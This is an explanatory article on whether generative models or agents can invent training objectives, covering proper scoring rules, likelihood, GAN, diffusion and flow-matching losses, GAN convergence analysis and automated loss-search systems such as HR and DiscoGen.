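# Can generative models invent their own objective functions, or only tune hand-crafted ones?

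## What a training objective is, and what inventing one would mean

A training objective, or loss, is a number computed from the outputs of a machine-learning model. Training reduces that number by adjusting the model's weights, the internal values that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A generative model learns from a collection of data, such as text or photographs, to produce new items of the same kind. Chatbots and image generators are familiar examples.

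People derived almost all the losses now in use, mostly from probability theory and with much trial and error. Researchers have also built programs that propose losses, test them and keep the ones that work. Whether those programs invent anything or only adjust formulas people gave them depends partly on what counts as an invention.

### From an error to a weight change

A toy language model continues the words "the cat sat on the" with either "mat" or "sofa". The model has a single weight, w, and gives "mat" the probability p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w)), a formula that turns any number into a probability. At the start, w is 0, so p is 0.5. The training text continues with "mat".

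The usual loss for such a model is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that it gave to the word that actually came. Here that is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. If the model had given "mat" a probability of 1, the loss would be 0, and the loss grows without limit as that probability shrinks towards 0. Next comes the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes when the weight changes. For this model and this loss the gradient works out as p − 1, which is −0.5 at the start: raise w slightly and the loss falls by about half that amount. Training then applies a rule known as gradient descent:

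new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate sets the size of the step. With a rate of 1, w goes from 0 to 0.5, the probability of "mat" rises to 0.62 and the loss drops to 0.47. A second step takes the probability to 0.71 and the loss to 0.35. Modern generative models have between a billion and a trillion weights but use the same rule, as *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) points out. The refinements used in practice mostly smooth and rescale the steps.

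If the loss is instead the squared shortfall, (1 − p)², and nothing else changes, the gradient at the start becomes −0.25, so the weight moves half as far. The difference is much larger when the model is badly wrong. At p = 0.01, the gradient is −0.99 with the logarithmic loss and about −0.02 with the squared loss, some fifty times smaller, so with the squared loss this model would barely learn from its worst mistakes. Yet both losses have the same best answer. If "mat" followed in seven texts out of ten, each would be lowest, on average, at p = 0.7 (losses with this property are called strictly proper). A new formula can therefore change how a model learns without changing which prediction is best.

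### Likelihood and the adversarial game

The toy model used the first of two established families of loss. Likelihood is the probability that a model gives to the data, and the loss is minus its logarithm. For a text of words x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, the logarithm turns the product of the separate probabilities into a sum:

loss = −[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + log p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) + …]

The bar means "given", so each term is the probability of the next word given all the words before it. Real systems use tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Language models get most of their general ability from this loss. Diffusion models, which make images by removing noise step by step, train on the squared gap between the network's output and a known target at a randomly chosen noise level. That loss can also be interpreted in terms of likelihood.

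The second family belongs to generative adversarial networks, or GANs. A GAN consists of two networks. The generator turns random numbers into samples, and the discriminator, D, gives each item it receives a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the item is real. Both networks train on one quantity:

V = average of log D(real item) + average of log(1 − D(generated item))

Training adjusts the discriminator to raise V and the generator to lower it. Suppose the discriminator gives real photographs 0.9 and generated ones 0.1. Then V is −0.21. If the generator improves until the discriminator can do no better than 0.5 on everything, V falls to −1.39. The formula doesn't include the probability that the generator assigns to a photograph, and Amo Alonso and Pavone identify the GAN loss as the only main type of loss without a likelihood interpretation. The GAN loss also depends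 partly on the discriminator, whose weights keep changing, whereas a likelihood loss function stays the same throughout training.

### Two readings of the question

The question "Can generative models invent their own objective functions?" is ambiguous, because the generative model could be the one trained on the objective or the one that proposes it.

On one reading, the question is about finding new losses for training generative models, such as GANs or language models. The method that finds the loss could be an evolutionary algorithm that mutates formulas or a second round of gradient descent, and need not be a generative model.

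On the other reading, the generative model invents the loss, and the system trained on that loss can be of any kind, such as an image classifier. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*. Their software, DiscoGen, produces research tasks for agents, which are language models that can write and run code. In one sample task, the agent receives an otherwise working codebase for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Two files are left blank for the agent to fill in, one for the network and one for the loss, a function that has to turn a batch of data into a single number. The agent can experiment in two training environments, and DiscoGen then tests the result in two others that the agent has never seen.

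The two readings overlap when a language model writes a loss for another generative model. Otherwise, evidence for one is weak evidence for the other. A GAN loss found by evolutionary search doesn't show that language models can invent objectives, and a good classifier loss written by a language model may be useless for training an image generator.

### The loss as a decision to hand over

An early and explicit version of the question came from research on computational creativity, the field that builds software to make art, music or mathematics. *Automating Generative Deep Learning for Artistic Purposes* (Berns, Broad and colleagues, 2021) goes through the steps by which artists build and use generative models, and lists decisions that a person normally makes but a system could make instead. The list includes the loss function, along with data curation, the network architecture, the learning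 rate and the selection of finished outputs.

Berns and colleagues discuss the loss briefly and rather cautiously. The basic loss term depends on the kind of model and is "the minimum requirement for successful training". Further terms can supplement or change it, and any such change will strongly affect what the model produces. The loss is therefore riskier to hand over to software than the selection of outputs, where a poor choice affects only one picture. Their concrete suggestion is also modest and concerns the *Big Sleep*, a notebook that the programmer Murdock shared online in early 2021 and that makes pictures from a written prompt. The notebook pairs an image generator with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image fits a text, and adjusts the generator's input until the score is good. Murdock had changed the loss so that CLIP scored patches of the picture instead of the whole.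 Berns and colleagues propose, without having tested it, that software could try other image manipulations from a library inside the loss calculation and rewrite the notebook's code accordingly.

Their example of outright invention is an older system by Simon Colton, one of the four. *Automatic Invention of Fitness Functions with Application to Scene Generation* (Colton, 2008) uses The Painting Fool, a program Colton had built as an automated artist. One part of the program composed scenes by combining evolution with hill-climbing, which means making small changes and keeping the improvements. This kind of evolution needs a fitness function, which scores good candidates high and bad ones low.

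*Computational Creativity* (Colton and Wiggins, 2012) describes the procedure. Each scene consisted of hundreds of rectangles representing buildings, and was meant to look something like downtown Manhattan from the Staten Island ferry. Colton first wrote the fitness function by hand, using positive and negative correlations between the rectangles' size, shape, colour and location. Such a function might reward scenes in which taller buildings stand nearer the middle. He then gave the concepts in his function to a second program, HR, and had it invent new functions of the same correlational type.

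HR was a mathematical discovery program, named after the mathematicians Hardy and Ramanujan. Colton (2008), in *Creativity Versus the Perception of Creativity in Computational Systems*, explains that it built new concepts using production rules that each added structure or a constraint to an existing concept. It then built on whichever concept scored highest on a weighted sum of measures of interestingness, with the weights set by the user. Starting from only multiplication, HR could arrive within ten minutes at the refactorable numbers, which are divisible by the number of divisors they have. For example, nine is refactorable because it has three divisors and is divisible by three. HR also conjectured that every odd refactorable number is a perfect square.

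HR supplied ten fitness functions for the cityscapes, and The Painting Fool evolved a scene to suit each. One function could only reach its maximum with more rectangles in the centre than the space allowed, so the evolved scene had buildings on top of each other, which nobody had asked for. Colton and Wiggins call this a novel idea, though "hardly Picasso-level imaginative thinking", and that seems about right.

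HR's functions were very different from a loss for a generative model. They only had to rank finished scenes, whereas a loss has to supply gradients for millions of weights. No scene was wrong, but a generative model has to match a collection of real data, and a surprising loss is more likely to produce a model that fails to learn than an appealing accident. Berns and colleagues offer the 2008 method only as a starting point, to be adapted to the constraints a loss has to meet.

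### Objective search and the outer score

An objective search is an automatic procedure that proposes training objectives, trains models with them and keeps the better ones. Its search space is the set of objectives it can express. It also needs a measure for ranking candidates, called the outer score.

Goldie and colleagues describe the same arrangement as two nested loops. In the inner loop, a model trains on one dataset with one candidate loss. In the outer loop, which they call the meta-loop, the agent receives the trained models' results and revises the loss. For example, an agent might develop a loss for image classifiers by trying it on two collections of labelled pictures. The final evaluation would then use a third collection that the agent never saw.

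The loss and the outer score are both numbers to be optimized, but the loss must guide every small adjustment of the weights, while the outer score only has to compare finished models. The outer score can therefore be a quantity with no usable gradient, such as the number of pictures that a classifier labels correctly. A person almost always chooses this score, so a search may produce a loss that no human would have written and still optimize entirely for a human's idea of a good result. The search also takes a lot of compute, because each candidate loss requires at least one training run.

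### Four levels of invention

"Invent" and "tune" are too coarse to describe what such searches do, so the assessments of particular systems below use a four-level scale.

1. Choosing or reweighting known losses. A variational autoencoder, another kind of generative model, trains on a sum of two terms: one for how well the model reconstructs its input, and one that keeps its internal code close to a simple distribution. A search that finds the second term should count for a quarter as much has worked at level 1.

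2. A new formula in the place of an old one. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) has an example made by people, an "energy loss" used instead of likelihood. It compares samples drawn from the model with the true data. One term rewards samples for being close to the truth, and another penalises them for all being alike. The model never has to state a probability.

3. A new kind of training signal. The discriminator was one when people first introduced it: the generator learned from the changing judgement of a second network, where earlier models had learned from the probability that they gave to the data.

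4. A new outer score. Image-generation researchers often rank models by FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares generated with real images through the features of a pretrained network. A system that dropped FID and began to rank its candidates by, say, how surprising their pictures are would have changed what counts as success.

The levels measure how far a search departs from what people gave it, and a reweighting may well improve a model more than a new formula does. A formula's level also depends on the search space. The energy loss, for example, builds on a score that the statistician Székely published in 2003. A search that picked it from a list would be at level 1, while one that arrived at the same formula by combining only distances and averages would be at level 2.

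Novelty is also hard to judge. Colton uses a distinction from Margaret Boden, a theorist of creativity, between ideas that are new to whoever has them and ideas that are new to everyone. He puts HR's refactorable numbers in the first group and believes its conjecture about the odd ones belongs in the second. A formula search that reproduces a published loss has at least found it independently, but a language model may not have, because the loss may have been in its training text. An agent's starting point matters too. Goldie and colleagues found that agents often stayed close to a working implementation when they began from one. They also report that in an earlier set of tasks, agents fell back on adjusting settings such as the learning rate, which does not reach level 1.

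The 2008 system belongs at level 2 because its formulas were new combinations of ingredients that Colton had supplied, with the reservation that they scored scenes and trained no model. There is also a case for level 4, because there was no higher automatic score for judging the scenes that HR's functions favoured. But people still looked at the pictures, and Colton and Wiggins remark that in evolutionary art the second-best tenth of the candidates has often interested people more than the top tenth, so the fitness function did not fully determine the final judgment. In *Twenty-Five Years of The Painting Fool Project*, Colton and Pérez Ferrer (2026) still find it reasonable to place the origin of such systems' creativity more with the programmer than with the software.

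## What a loss must satisfy to train a generative model correctly

A generative model is usually meant to produce items about as often as they occur in the data. If a fifth of the photographs show dogs, about a fifth of the generated pictures should too. To suit this task, a loss must have its lowest average over the data when, and only when, the model's probabilities equal the true ones.

Write p(x) for the true probability of an item x, q(x) for the model's probability, and L(q, x) for the loss when x turns up. The condition is then

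Σ p(x) L(p, x) < Σ p(x) L(q, x), for every q that differs from p

where Σ means a sum over all possible items. This is the definition of a strictly proper loss. If the two sides can also be equal, the loss is merely proper: the truth is one of the best answers, but others may tie with it. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give the general theory, in terms of rewards where machine learning uses losses. The subject began with weather forecasts. As Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, recount, Glenn Brier wanted a score in 1950 that a dishonest forecaster couldn't game.

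### A biased coin

Suppose a coin lands heads 80% of the time and a model reports a probability q of heads. The table gives the average loss for four values of q under three losses. Two are the logarithmic and squared losses from the toy language model, applied to the side that came up. The third is absolute error, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave that side.

| Reported q | Logarithmic | Squared | Absolute |
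|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| 1.0 | infinite | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The logarithmic and squared losses are again lowest at the true value, here 0.8. The average absolute error is 0.8 − 0.6q, which falls steadily until q reaches 1. A model trained on it would become certain of heads, and a language model trained that way would always continue with the most common next word. Gneiting and Raftery call this rule the "linear score" and find it improper despite its intuitive appeal.

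Experts make this kind of mistake too. In survival analysis, which estimates the time until an event such as a death, researchers have long used a 1999 version of the squared score. Waghmare and Ziegel report that nobody showed it was improper until Rindt and colleagues did in 2022.

Valid losses are nevertheless easy to make. For a two-sided outcome, take any smooth curve H(q) that bends downwards everywhere between 0 and 1, and write H′(q) for its slope. Then set

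loss if heads = H(q) + (1 − q) H′(q)

loss if tails = H(q) − q H′(q)

If the true probability is p, the average loss is H(q) + (p − q) H′(q), which is the height at p of the tangent to the curve H at q. A curve that bends downwards lies below its tangents and meets each one only where they touch, so the average loss is lowest when q equals p. The curve q(1 − q) produces the squared loss. The curve √(q(1 − q)) produces a less familiar but equally valid loss, which is ½√((1 − q)/q) for heads. Gneiting and Raftery prove a general version for any set of outcomes. They also prove the converse, that every strictly proper loss comes from a curve of this kind, apart from some irregular cases.

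A program could therefore write valid new formulas indefinitely without discovering anything. These formulas would count as level 2 on the scale of invention, so reaching level 2 alone is a rather weak achievement.

### Losses that depend only on what happened

When there are more than two possible outcomes, the logarithmic loss depends only on q(x), the probability that the model gave to the outcome x that occurred, while the squared loss also depends on the probabilities of the other outcomes. *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces* (Dawid, Lauritzen and Parry, 2011) states that, in this case, a proper loss that depends only on x and q(x) must have the form a(x) − λ ln q(x). Here λ is a positive constant and a(x) doesn't depend on the model, so neither changes which prediction is best. The usual reference for this uniqueness result is *Expected Information as Expected Utility*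 (Bernardo, 1979), although *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* (Bickel, 2007) credits an earlier proof to Shuford and colleagues in 1966.

Suppose the loss is a smooth function s of the probability the model gives to the outcome that occurs. The average loss must be lowest when the model's probabilities match the true ones, so moving a tiny amount of probability from one outcome to another at that point must leave the average loss unchanged. Adding probability to an outcome with probability p changes the average loss at a rate of p × s′(p), so this product must be the same for every outcome. With three outcomes, two of the probabilities can take almost any values while the third makes up the total, so the product must be constant for all p. Only a logarithm has a slope proportional to 1/p, so the loss must be logarithmic. With two outcomes, the product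 only has to match at p and 1 − p, which allows the squared loss and many others.

With many outcomes, the squared loss becomes 1 − 2q(x) + Σ q(y)², where the sum covers every possible outcome y. The sum is manageable for a single word, and Waghmare and Ziegel note that Shao and colleagues explored such losses for large language models in 2024. For a whole text, the sum would cover all possible texts. The logarithmic loss needs only the probability of the observed text, which partly explains why language models use it.

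Images raise a different difficulty. A network can easily give every possible image a positive number, higher for likelier images, but turning those numbers into probabilities means dividing by their total over all possible images. Nobody can compute this total, called the normalising constant. Parry, Dawid and Lauritzen (2011), in *Proper local scoring rules*, avoided this problem for continuous quantities by letting the loss depend on derivatives of q at the observed point as well as its value. Proper losses of this kind exist when the highest derivative is of even order (second, fourth and so on) but not when it is odd, and none of them needs the normalising constant.

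The best-known case, score matching, is older. Aapo Hyvärinen proposed it in 2005. In one dimension the loss is

(ln q)″ + ½ ((ln q)′)²

where the dashes mark first and second derivatives. Multiplying q by a constant only adds a constant to ln q, and the derivatives remove it. For a bell curve of fixed width 1 centred on m, the loss works out as ½(x − m)² − 1, which is lowest on average when m is the mean of the data. In general, minimising this loss minimises the average squared gap between the slopes of the true and modelled log-probabilities. If the slopes agree everywhere, so do the distributions.

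### Training from samples alone

A GAN's generator produces samples but no probabilities, so one option is to compare samples directly, as the energy loss does. This loss is the average of the distance between a model sample and a real item, raised to a power β, minus half the same average for two model samples. Gneiting and Raftery show that it is strictly proper for any β between 0 and 2. At exactly 2, it depends only on the model's mean, so a model that always produced the average item would score as well as a perfect one. An objective search that could adjust β might therefore turn a valid loss into a useless one with a very small change to the formula.

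In *Proper Losses for Discrete Generative Models*, Frongillo, Kimpara and Waggoner (2022) work out which losses remain valid for discrete data when both the model and the data are available only as samples. With a fixed number of draws, the loss must be a polynomial in the probabilities, and the number of draws must exceed its degree. A logarithm isn't a polynomial, so no such loss can match the logarithmic loss on average. They recover the logarithmic loss by making the number of draws random.

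GANs use a second network instead. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, show what this achieves by first holding the generator fixed. An item x contributes

p(x) log D(x) + q(x) log(1 − D(x))

to the quantity V that the discriminator D is trained to raise. The contribution peaks where its slope is zero, at p(x)/D(x) = q(x)/(1 − D(x)), so the best discriminator is

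D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

Suppose there are only two possible pictures, a cat and a dog. The cat makes up 80% of the real data, and the generator produces each picture half the time. The best discriminator gives the cat 0.8/1.3, or 0.62, and the dog 0.2/0.7, or 0.29. With these values, V is −1.285, slightly above the −1.386 (−ln 4) it reaches when the two distributions are equal.

The excess is always twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence, here 0.051. A divergence measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero only when they are equal. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(p/q) over real data, which is the amount by which a model's logarithmic loss exceeds the lowest possible value. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the average of the KL divergences of p and q from their midpoint, (p + q)/2. It ranges from 0 to log 2, or 0.69 (*The Little Book of Generative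 AI Foundations*, 2026). The generator therefore does best when it matches the data distribution exactly.

This proof assumes that the networks have unlimited capacity and that the discriminator is optimal after every generator update. Goodfellow and colleagues instead alternated single discriminator and generator steps, because training the discriminator fully each time would take too much computation and would overfit a finite dataset. They also suggested training the generator to maximise log D on its own samples instead of minimising log(1 − D). Both objectives have the same fixed point, but maximising log D gives stronger gradients early in training.

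### A family of adversarial losses, and the Wasserstein distance

The logarithms in the GAN loss are only one choice. Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka (2016), in *f-GAN*, begin with any convex function f, one that bends upwards, with f(1) = 0. Its f-divergence is

average over generated items of f(p(x)/q(x))

The ratio p/q averages to 1 over generated items. Because f is convex, the average of f(p/q) is never below f evaluated at the average ratio, which is f(1) = 0. If f is strictly convex at 1, the average of f(p/q) is zero only when p equals q.

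The ratio itself is unknown, but a convex curve is also the upper edge of all the straight lines that lie beneath it. Nowozin and colleagues have the second network output a number T(x) for each item, which selects the slope of one such line. This gives a lower bound that needs only samples:

f-divergence ≥ average of T(real item) − average of f\*(T(generated item))

The function f\*, the convex conjugate of f, gives how far down each line must sit. The bound is exact when T(x) = f′(p(x)/q(x)). Training raises the right-hand side by adjusting T and lowers it by adjusting the generator, as in the original GAN.

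For example, f(u) = (u − 1)² has the conjugate t²/4 + t. In the world of cats and dogs, the ratios are 1.6 and 0.4, the best T values are 1.2 and −1.2, and both sides equal 0.36. Other choices of f give the KL divergence, its reverse, and the original GAN loss. In principle, every convex function that curves at 1 defines a valid adversarial loss. Waghmare and Ziegel add that only KL corresponds to a proper loss computed item by item. The other divergences need something like the second network to estimate the ratio.

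Valid f-divergences can still be poor training losses. Suppose all real items sit at 0 on a line and all generated ones at θ. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.69 whether θ is 5 or 0.01, and drops to 0 only when θ is exactly 0. *Wasserstein GAN* (2017) gives the same example with parallel lines and proposes the Wasserstein or earth-mover distance instead, which is the least work needed to move one pile of probability onto the other. In this example the distance equals the size of θ, so it falls steadily as the generated items approach the real ones. *A Mathematical Introduction to Generative Adversarial Nets (GAN)* (2020) points out that choosing another convex f would not help.

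The work of moving probability is hard to compute directly, but it has an equivalent form that Gonzalez, Kant and Miikkulainen (2021), in *Evolving GAN Formulations for Higher Quality Image Synthesis*, set out:

distance = largest possible value of [average of T(generated) − average of T(real)]

The maximum is over 1-Lipschitz functions T, meaning functions whose output never changes faster than their input. A second network, constrained to satisfy this condition, again supplies T. The Wasserstein distance and the Jensen-Shannon divergence are both zero only when the distributions match, so the same generator minimizes both.

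It matters that the distance compares whole distributions. Gneiting and Raftery consider a related score, the average squared distance from the model's samples to one observation at a time. This score is improper because a model does best by putting every sample at the mean of the data.

### Diffusion and flow matching as regression

Regression means training a network to predict a number, usually by minimising the squared error. The best prediction is then the average of the possible answers, so predicting a picture directly would probably produce a blurred one. Diffusion models and the closely related flow-matching models avoid this by predicting the direction in which to change the image at each moment, instead of the final picture.

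In flow matching, each training example combines a noise sample x₀, a data item x₁ and a time t between 0 and 1. The network takes as input t and the point (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁, which lies on the straight line between x₀ and x₁. It outputs a prediction of the velocity, x₁ − x₀, and the loss is the squared error of that prediction. Generation starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted velocities from time 0 to time 1.

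Suppose 80% of the data are at +1 and 20% at −1, and the noise follows a standard bell curve around 0. At time 0, a point at 0.3 could be headed for either value. The average destination is 0.6, so the best predicted velocity is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. By time 0.9, a point at 0.8 is almost certainly headed for +1, and the best velocity is 2, which takes it there in the remaining 0.1 units of time. The predictions shift from averaging over both destinations to pointing at one of them, and the finished samples are 80% at +1 and 20% at −1.

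The training loss doesn't need the average velocity at each point, which is usually impossible to compute. *Generative Models* (2026) and *Transition Flow Matching* (2026) both give the theorem that regression on the velocities of individual pairs has exactly the same gradient as regression on their average. The gradients match because the scatter of individual velocities around their average adds a term to the loss that doesn't depend on the model's weights.

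The route can also vary widely, because infinitely many velocity fields carry the noise distribution to the data distribution, as *Newton Matching for Generative Modeling* (2026) notes. *FlowOpt Policy* (2026) adds that the result holds for any way of pairing noise with data. There is less freedom to replace the squared error, because absolute error would train the network towards the median velocity instead of the average. In the example, about 5% of the samples would then end at −1 instead of 20%, much as absolute error made the coin model overconfident.

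Diffusion training follows the same pattern, and the target is usually the noise in a noisy image. For Gaussian noise, the average noise at a given point is proportional to the slope of the log-probability of noisy images, which score matching estimates. Waghmare and Ziegel attribute the rise of diffusion models partly to advances in score matching.

### When the choice of loss changes the result

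Infinitely many losses are valid, but they all share one optimum. If a model could represent the data distribution exactly, had unlimited data and trained perfectly, replacing one valid loss with another would not change the finished model. A new valid loss found by a search is therefore usually another way to reach the same optimum, though it may still be useful if it makes training faster or more reliable.

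Real models can't represent their data exactly, and then the loss affects where training ends. Nowozin and colleagues demonstrated this by fitting a single bell curve to a mixture of bell curves, a task with no perfect answer. These were the best fits:

| Divergence | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| KL (same as likelihood) | 1.01 | 1.83 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 1.31 | 1.75 |
| Reverse KL | 1.58 | 1.63 |
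| Pearson | 0.57 | 1.93 |

KL becomes very large if the model gives almost no probability to something that occurs, so it favours a wide curve that covers everything. Reverse KL averages over the model's own samples and penalises those that fall where data are rare, so the fit is narrower. Each trained model scored best on its own divergence. The model trained with Pearson had a reverse KL of 0.55, compared with 0.24 for the one trained on reverse KL. More data would not settle which is better, because proper losses can rank imperfect models differently even with infinite data, as Waghmare and Ziegel stress. This effect applies to every generator, but the experiment has only two adjustable numbers, so it doesn't indicate how large the effect is in a modern image generator.

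With any valid loss, training on finite data can only average over the examples available, and the distribution that minimises that average is the training set itself. A perfect minimiser would therefore only reproduce its training examples. A model's usefulness on new material depends partly on how it falls short of the minimum, and Waghmare and Ziegel observe that proper losses differ in this respect as well. They add that, under fairly weak conditions, two distributions can be arbitrarily close as measured by a proper loss and still disagree about the extremes, so a model with an excellent loss may be badly wrong about very rare events.

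The validity condition also assumes that the goal is to copy the data, and often it isn't. In the *Big Sleep* notebook, the loss measured how well a picture fitted a prompt. Forecasters of extreme weather use losses that give more weight to dangerous outcomes, and these can remain proper. Gonzalez and colleagues describe a loss that breaks the condition, a classifier loss called Baikal that an earlier evolutionary search discovered. When the output is almost right, Baikal rises sharply instead of continuing to fall, which discourages overconfidence. By the standard of the coin example Baikal is wrong, because a model that is rightly certain incurs a higher loss than one that hedges. A test for strict propriety would have rejected it, even though it improved classification accuracy, which was what its search had measured.

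## Why stable training leaves only a few losses in use

There are infinitely many valid losses, but GAN researchers mostly choose from a handful, and nearly all language model developers pretrain with the same one. A loss's validity determines only where the optimum is. Gradient descent still has to reach it, and when two networks train against each other, it can fail even in a problem with two parameters.

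### The Dirac-GAN

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, constructed such a problem and called it the Dirac-GAN. As in the earlier Wasserstein example, all real items sit at 0 on a line and all generated ones at θ. The discriminator gives an item at x the score ψx, where a high score means "generated", so its one weight is the slope ψ. Both networks train on

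L = f(ψθ) + f(0)

which the discriminator raises and the generator lowers. The choice of f is the choice of loss: f(t) = −ln(1 + e^(−t)) gives the original GAN loss, and f(t) = t gives the Wasserstein one. The only equilibrium is θ = 0 and ψ = 0, where the generated items coincide with the real ones and the discriminator scores everything alike.

With a learning rate h, one update of both networks is

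new θ = θ − hψ f′(ψθ)

new ψ = ψ + hθ f′(ψθ)

Close to the equilibrium, ψθ is nearly zero, so f′(ψθ) is nearly f′(0), which is ½ for the original loss. With h = 0.1 the updates become

new θ = θ − 0.05ψ

new ψ = ψ + 0.05θ

Suppose training starts with θ = 0.1 and ψ = 0. The generated items lie slightly to the right of the real ones, so the discriminator's slope rises and pushes them left. The slope is steepest when they reach 0, so they move past it. The same thing then happens on the other side, and a full cycle takes about 126 updates.

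Squaring the two updates and adding them gives

new θ² + new ψ² = 1.0025 (θ² + ψ²)

so the distance from the equilibrium grows by about 0.125% a step, or 3.5 times in 1,000 steps. A smaller learning rate slows the growth but can't stop it. If the networks take turns, so that the discriminator responds to the generator's new position, the growth disappears and the circling remains.

Mescheder and colleagues express this through eigenvalues, numbers that describe how a system moves near an equilibrium. A negative real part means the distance to the equilibrium shrinks, a positive one means it grows, and an imaginary part means rotation. The eigenvalues here are +f′(0)i and −f′(0)i. Their real part is zero, so nothing pulls the two networks towards the equilibrium.

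### What a gradient penalty changes

A gradient penalty is an extra term in the discriminator's loss that grows with the steepness of its scores. In the Dirac-GAN it is (γ/2)ψ², where γ sets its strength, and the discriminator's update becomes

new ψ = ψ + h(θ f′(ψθ) − γψ)

The eigenvalues are then −γ/2 ± √(γ²/4 − f′(0)²). Their real part is negative for every positive γ, so training converges if the learning rate is small enough. With γ = 1 and f′(0) = ½, the square root is zero, so both eigenvalues equal −½ and the rotation stops. From the same starting point as before, the distance falls from 0.1 to below 0.005 within 100 steps. A larger γ can slow convergence. At γ = 5, one eigenvalue is about −0.05, which makes the last part of the approach ten times slower than at γ = 1.

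Near the equilibrium, f affects training only through its slope at zero, f′(0), which sets how fast the networks circle. The Wasserstein loss has slope 1, so the networks circle twice as fast as they do with the original loss. Without a penalty, a search over thousands of functions f would not find one that makes training converge on this problem.

This rule has exceptions. If random noise is added to both real and generated items, as is common, the curvature f″(0) also matters. Noise makes the original loss, which has negative curvature, converge, but it doesn't help the Wasserstein loss, whose f is a straight line. The non-saturating loss, in which the generator maximises log D, also converges without a penalty, but extremely slowly.

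Mescheder and colleagues argue that one point on a line captures a real feature of photographs, which occupy a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel values. The GAN loss does not flatten the discriminator's slope at right angles to that surface, so the discriminator keeps pushing the generator off it. If the data filled the whole space, plain GAN training would converge near the equilibrium under suitable assumptions.

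The kind of penalty also matters. The best-known one comes from WGAN-GP, a version of the Wasserstein GAN, and keeps the discriminator's steepness near 1 instead of 0. The generator is therefore still pushed when its output is already right, and WGAN-GP fails to converge on the Dirac-GAN. It has nevertheless worked well on real images, which Mescheder and colleagues acknowledge but do not explain. They prove that general GANs with penalties centred on 0 converge if they start close enough to the equilibrium. Their version, now known as R1, penalises steepness only at the real items. They used it to train generators on all 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photo collection, where generators trained without a penalty soon produced only a few kinds of picture (mode collapse).

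### Seven losses under equal tuning

By 2017 there were many rival GAN losses, each with a paper reporting that it beat the others. In *Are GANs Created Equal?* (2017), Lucic, Kurach and colleagues compared seven of them more fairly. All used the same network architecture, except that BEGAN needs a different kind of discriminator. For each loss and each of four datasets, they tried 100 random combinations of settings such as the learning rate. They then retrained with the best combination 50 times, each time from different random starting weights. Repeating the study on a single graphics processor would take nearly seven years.

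The table shows the average FID of those 50 runs, excluding outliers, and lower is better. *On Convergence and Stability of GANs* (Kodali, Abernethy and colleagues, 2017) introduces DRAGAN, which adds a gradient penalty around the real data to the original loss.

| Loss | Digits (MNIST) | Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | Small photos (CIFAR-10) | Faces (CelebA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (minimax) | 9.8 | 29.6 | 72.7 | 65.6 |
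| Non-saturating | 6.8 | 26.5 | 58.5 | 55.0 |
| Least squares | 7.8 | 30.7 | 87.1 | 53.9 |
| Wasserstein | 6.7 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 41.3 |
| WGAN-GP | 20.3 | 24.5 | 55.8 | 30.0 |
| DRAGAN | 7.6 | 27.7 | 69.8 | 42.3 |
| BEGAN | 13.1 | 22.9 | 71.4 | 38.9 |

Lucic and colleagues concluded that most of the models "can reach similar scores" with enough tuning and restarts, and people have cited the study for that ever since. Their table supports a weaker claim, because on faces the worst loss scored more than twice as high as the best, a gap far larger than the variation between runs. The study does show that no ranking held across datasets, since WGAN-GP was the best on faces and the worst on digits. They also found no evidence that any loss consistently beat the non-saturating one from the original 2014 paper. The plain Wasserstein loss did score better than the non-saturating loss on all four datasets,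 but by only 0.1 on digits.

The penalties don't always help either. Adding one to the Wasserstein loss improved the FID on faces from 41.3 to 30.0 but tripled it on digits.

The most useful result is probably that a weak loss with a large tuning budget could beat a strong one with a small budget. With little tuning, the differences between losses were too noisy to establish. A person or program that proposes a new loss can therefore make it look good by tuning it more than the losses it is compared with.

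### A relativistic loss with two penalties

Interest in GAN losses faded as diffusion models took over image generation. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, returned to the subject with a model called R3GAN. It combines parts that people had already published, and its loss comes from Jolicoeur-Martineau (2018), in *The relativistic discriminator*. The original discriminator scores each item separately. The relativistic one compares a generated item with a real one, and the quantity for training is

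average of f(D(generated) − D(real))

The relativistic loss pairs each generated item with a real one, which is meant to prevent mode collapse. With separate scores, the discriminator may draw a single boundary between real and generated items, and the generator can lower its loss by moving everything just across that boundary, near a few real items. Pairing in effect maintains a boundary around every real item, so the generator can't leave some of them out. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier proof that the original loss has exponentially many bad local minima of this kind and the relativistic loss has none.

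Training can fail to converge even when the loss has no bad minima. In the Dirac-GAN, D(generated) − D(real) is ψθ − 0, so the relativistic loss reduces to f(ψθ) and training circles as before. Huang and colleagues prove that training with this loss fails to converge on data of this type. They add two penalties on the discriminator's steepness, R1 at real items and R2 at generated ones, and show that with either penalty all the eigenvalues at the equilibrium have negative real parts.

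The proof covers only training that is already near the equilibrium, and the first experiment shows how much that leaves out. It used small images, each made of three handwritten digits, with all 1,000 possible combinations in equal numbers.

| Loss and penalties | Combinations produced | KL divergence from equal numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Original, R1 | training failed | training failed |
| Relativistic, R1 | training failed | training failed |
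| Original, R1 and R2 | 693 | 0.93 |
| Relativistic, R1 and R2 | 1,000 | 0.08 |

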